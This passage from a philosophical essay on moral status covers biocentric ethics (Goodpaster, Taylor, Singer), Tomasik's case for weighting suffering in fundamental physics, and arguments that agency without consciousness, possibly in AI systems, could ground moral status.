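In 1978 the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster argued that being alive is enough for moral consideration. He pointed out that Feinberg's list of what mere things lack includes "latent tendencies" and "direction of growth", both of which trees have. Feinberg can exclude trees only by also requiring something like belief. Goodpaster also suggested that feeling evolved because it helps animals avoid threats to their lives, so life looks more basic than feeling. But how a capacity evolved doesn't settle what matters. Parents' love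 for their children presumably evolved because it helped to spread genes, but it doesn't follow that the genes matter more than the children.

Paul Taylor (1981), in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, built a system of ethics around living things. (He is not the Taylor who criticised Rosenblueth and Wiener.) As Hettinger explains in *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, Taylor regards every organism as a goal-directed centre of life with a good of its own. We can take a tree's point of view without supposing that it is conscious, by judging whether events, such as a bulldozer crushing its roots, are good or bad for it. Taylor therefore rejects the claim that only creatures that learn and judge outcomes have aims.

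Gene Spitler objected that organisms don't pursue their own good, and that Taylor's view would make killing a wildflower as bad as killing a person. Taylor (1983) replied in *In Defense of Biocentrism* that his outlook was reasonable and had no such unacceptable consequences. Singer argues in *The Environment*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, that talk of plants seeking their own good is only a metaphor, since one could equally say that a river strives to reach the sea, or that a guided missile's good is to blow itself up with its target.

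The comparison with the river is weak because many plants detect a shortage of water and respond to it, while a river detects nothing. The missile is a better comparison because it does detect its target. To deny the missile moral standing, Taylor would have to say that its purposes belong to its makers or that it isn't alive. Either way, the tree's moral standing no longer comes from being goal-directed. Taylor left open whether self-regulating machines could have a good of their own. The philosopher Bruckner looks for a position between Singer's and Taylor's, and proposes that anything that continually produces and renews itself while adapting to its surroundings has a good of its own.

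Singer also asks how anyone could compare the good of different plants. Most people would rather save a two-thousand-year-old Huon pine than a tussock of grass, but he suspects this reflects their awe at the tree more than its intrinsic value. Goodpaster had already separated whether something deserves consideration from how much it deserves. This distinction protects his view from the objection, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the pine and the grass.

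#### Suffering in physics

Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, argues for giving some moral weight even to fundamental physics. He estimates that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, while there are about 10¹⁰ people. If each atom had 10⁻⁷⁰ times as much sentience as a person, the total for the atoms would be

10⁸⁰ × 10⁻⁷⁰ = 10¹⁰

which is as much as for all of humanity.

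Tomasik thinks the weight should be more than zero because nobody can say where a process becomes too simple to matter. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove, and two protons that come close together repel each other. Described abstractly enough, the hand and the protons both withdraw when a certain condition holds. He adds that a magnetic train falls until its magnets push it back up and it settles in a "happy" equilibrium. This is the equilibrium problem again, but Tomasik accepts the result that Nagel and Bedau wanted to avoid.

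A property can lack a sharp boundary without everything having at least a little of it. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but a single grain is not a heap, even a very small one. On the learning-and-evaluation account, a proton has no goals at all because, like a marble, it neither learns nor evaluates anything.

Tomasik could reply that we shouldn't be completely certain of this, and that even a tiny chance that atoms suffer would outweigh everything else if there were enough atoms. But the same reasoning would let almost any claim about a large enough number determine our decisions, however unlikely the claim was. Tomasik himself suggests spending only about a quarter of one's effort on the most speculative possibilities, such as suffering in physics, and the rest on animals, insects and future digital minds. He also admits that he can hardly tell which physical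 processes would involve more suffering, so even someone who agreed with him would not know what to do about it.

### Agency as a ground of moral status

If desires can matter without feeling, a computer might deserve moral concern without being conscious. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that this is a realistic possibility in the near future. They treat consciousness and what they call robust agency as two separate routes to moral status.

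A program that learns to play noughts and crosses pursues a goal in some sense, but Long, Sebo and colleagues set such simple programs aside. A robust agent must have beliefs, desires and intentions that together produce its behaviour. Some philosophers think that getting what one wants makes one's life go better. If so, such an agent could be better or worse off without feeling anything. Some agents can also accept or reject their own desires, which makes the desires theirs in a stronger sense. Agents that can assess their reasons can make agreements with each other. In the Kantian tradition, rational agents deserve a kind of respect that goes beyond compassion.

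Long, Sebo and colleagues acknowledge that this route to moral status is more controversial than the one based on consciousness, because many philosophers think that only conscious beings have moral status. They conclude only that the possibility is serious enough for AI companies to start taking low-cost precautions. They also warn against mistakes in both directions. Treating a mere object as if it had interests, for example, could divert help from people and animals that need it.

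A rat that judges expected outcomes has something like beliefs and desires, so it would probably qualify as a simple robust agent. A program that passed an outcome devaluation test might qualify too. A defender of the learning-and-evaluation account could agree that this program had goals and still deny that frustrating them would wrong it, because the account doesn't cover whether goals matter without feeling.

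In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called this kind of concern for AI premature and dangerous. He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious and worried that people would demand rights for systems that only seemed conscious. This is an objection to the argument that AI systems might matter morally because they might be conscious. It doesn't rebut the argument that agency might be enough, though anyone who thinks only conscious beings matter will reject that argument too.

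Mogensen defends moral status without feeling on different grounds in *Once More Without Feeling*, arguing that an agent could be autonomous without having any welfare, and that its autonomy could still merit respect. If so, overriding its decision might wrong it without making it worse off. This would give people a reason to respect some agents that have no interests, but it would not obviously extend to rats, which may not govern themselves in Mogensen's sense.

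Delon, in *Agential value*, argues that things could go well or badly for beings that feel nothing, and that such beings would have some moral status. But it is hard to say what would count as things going badly for them, just as it was hard to say for the program whose rewards an engineer reversed.
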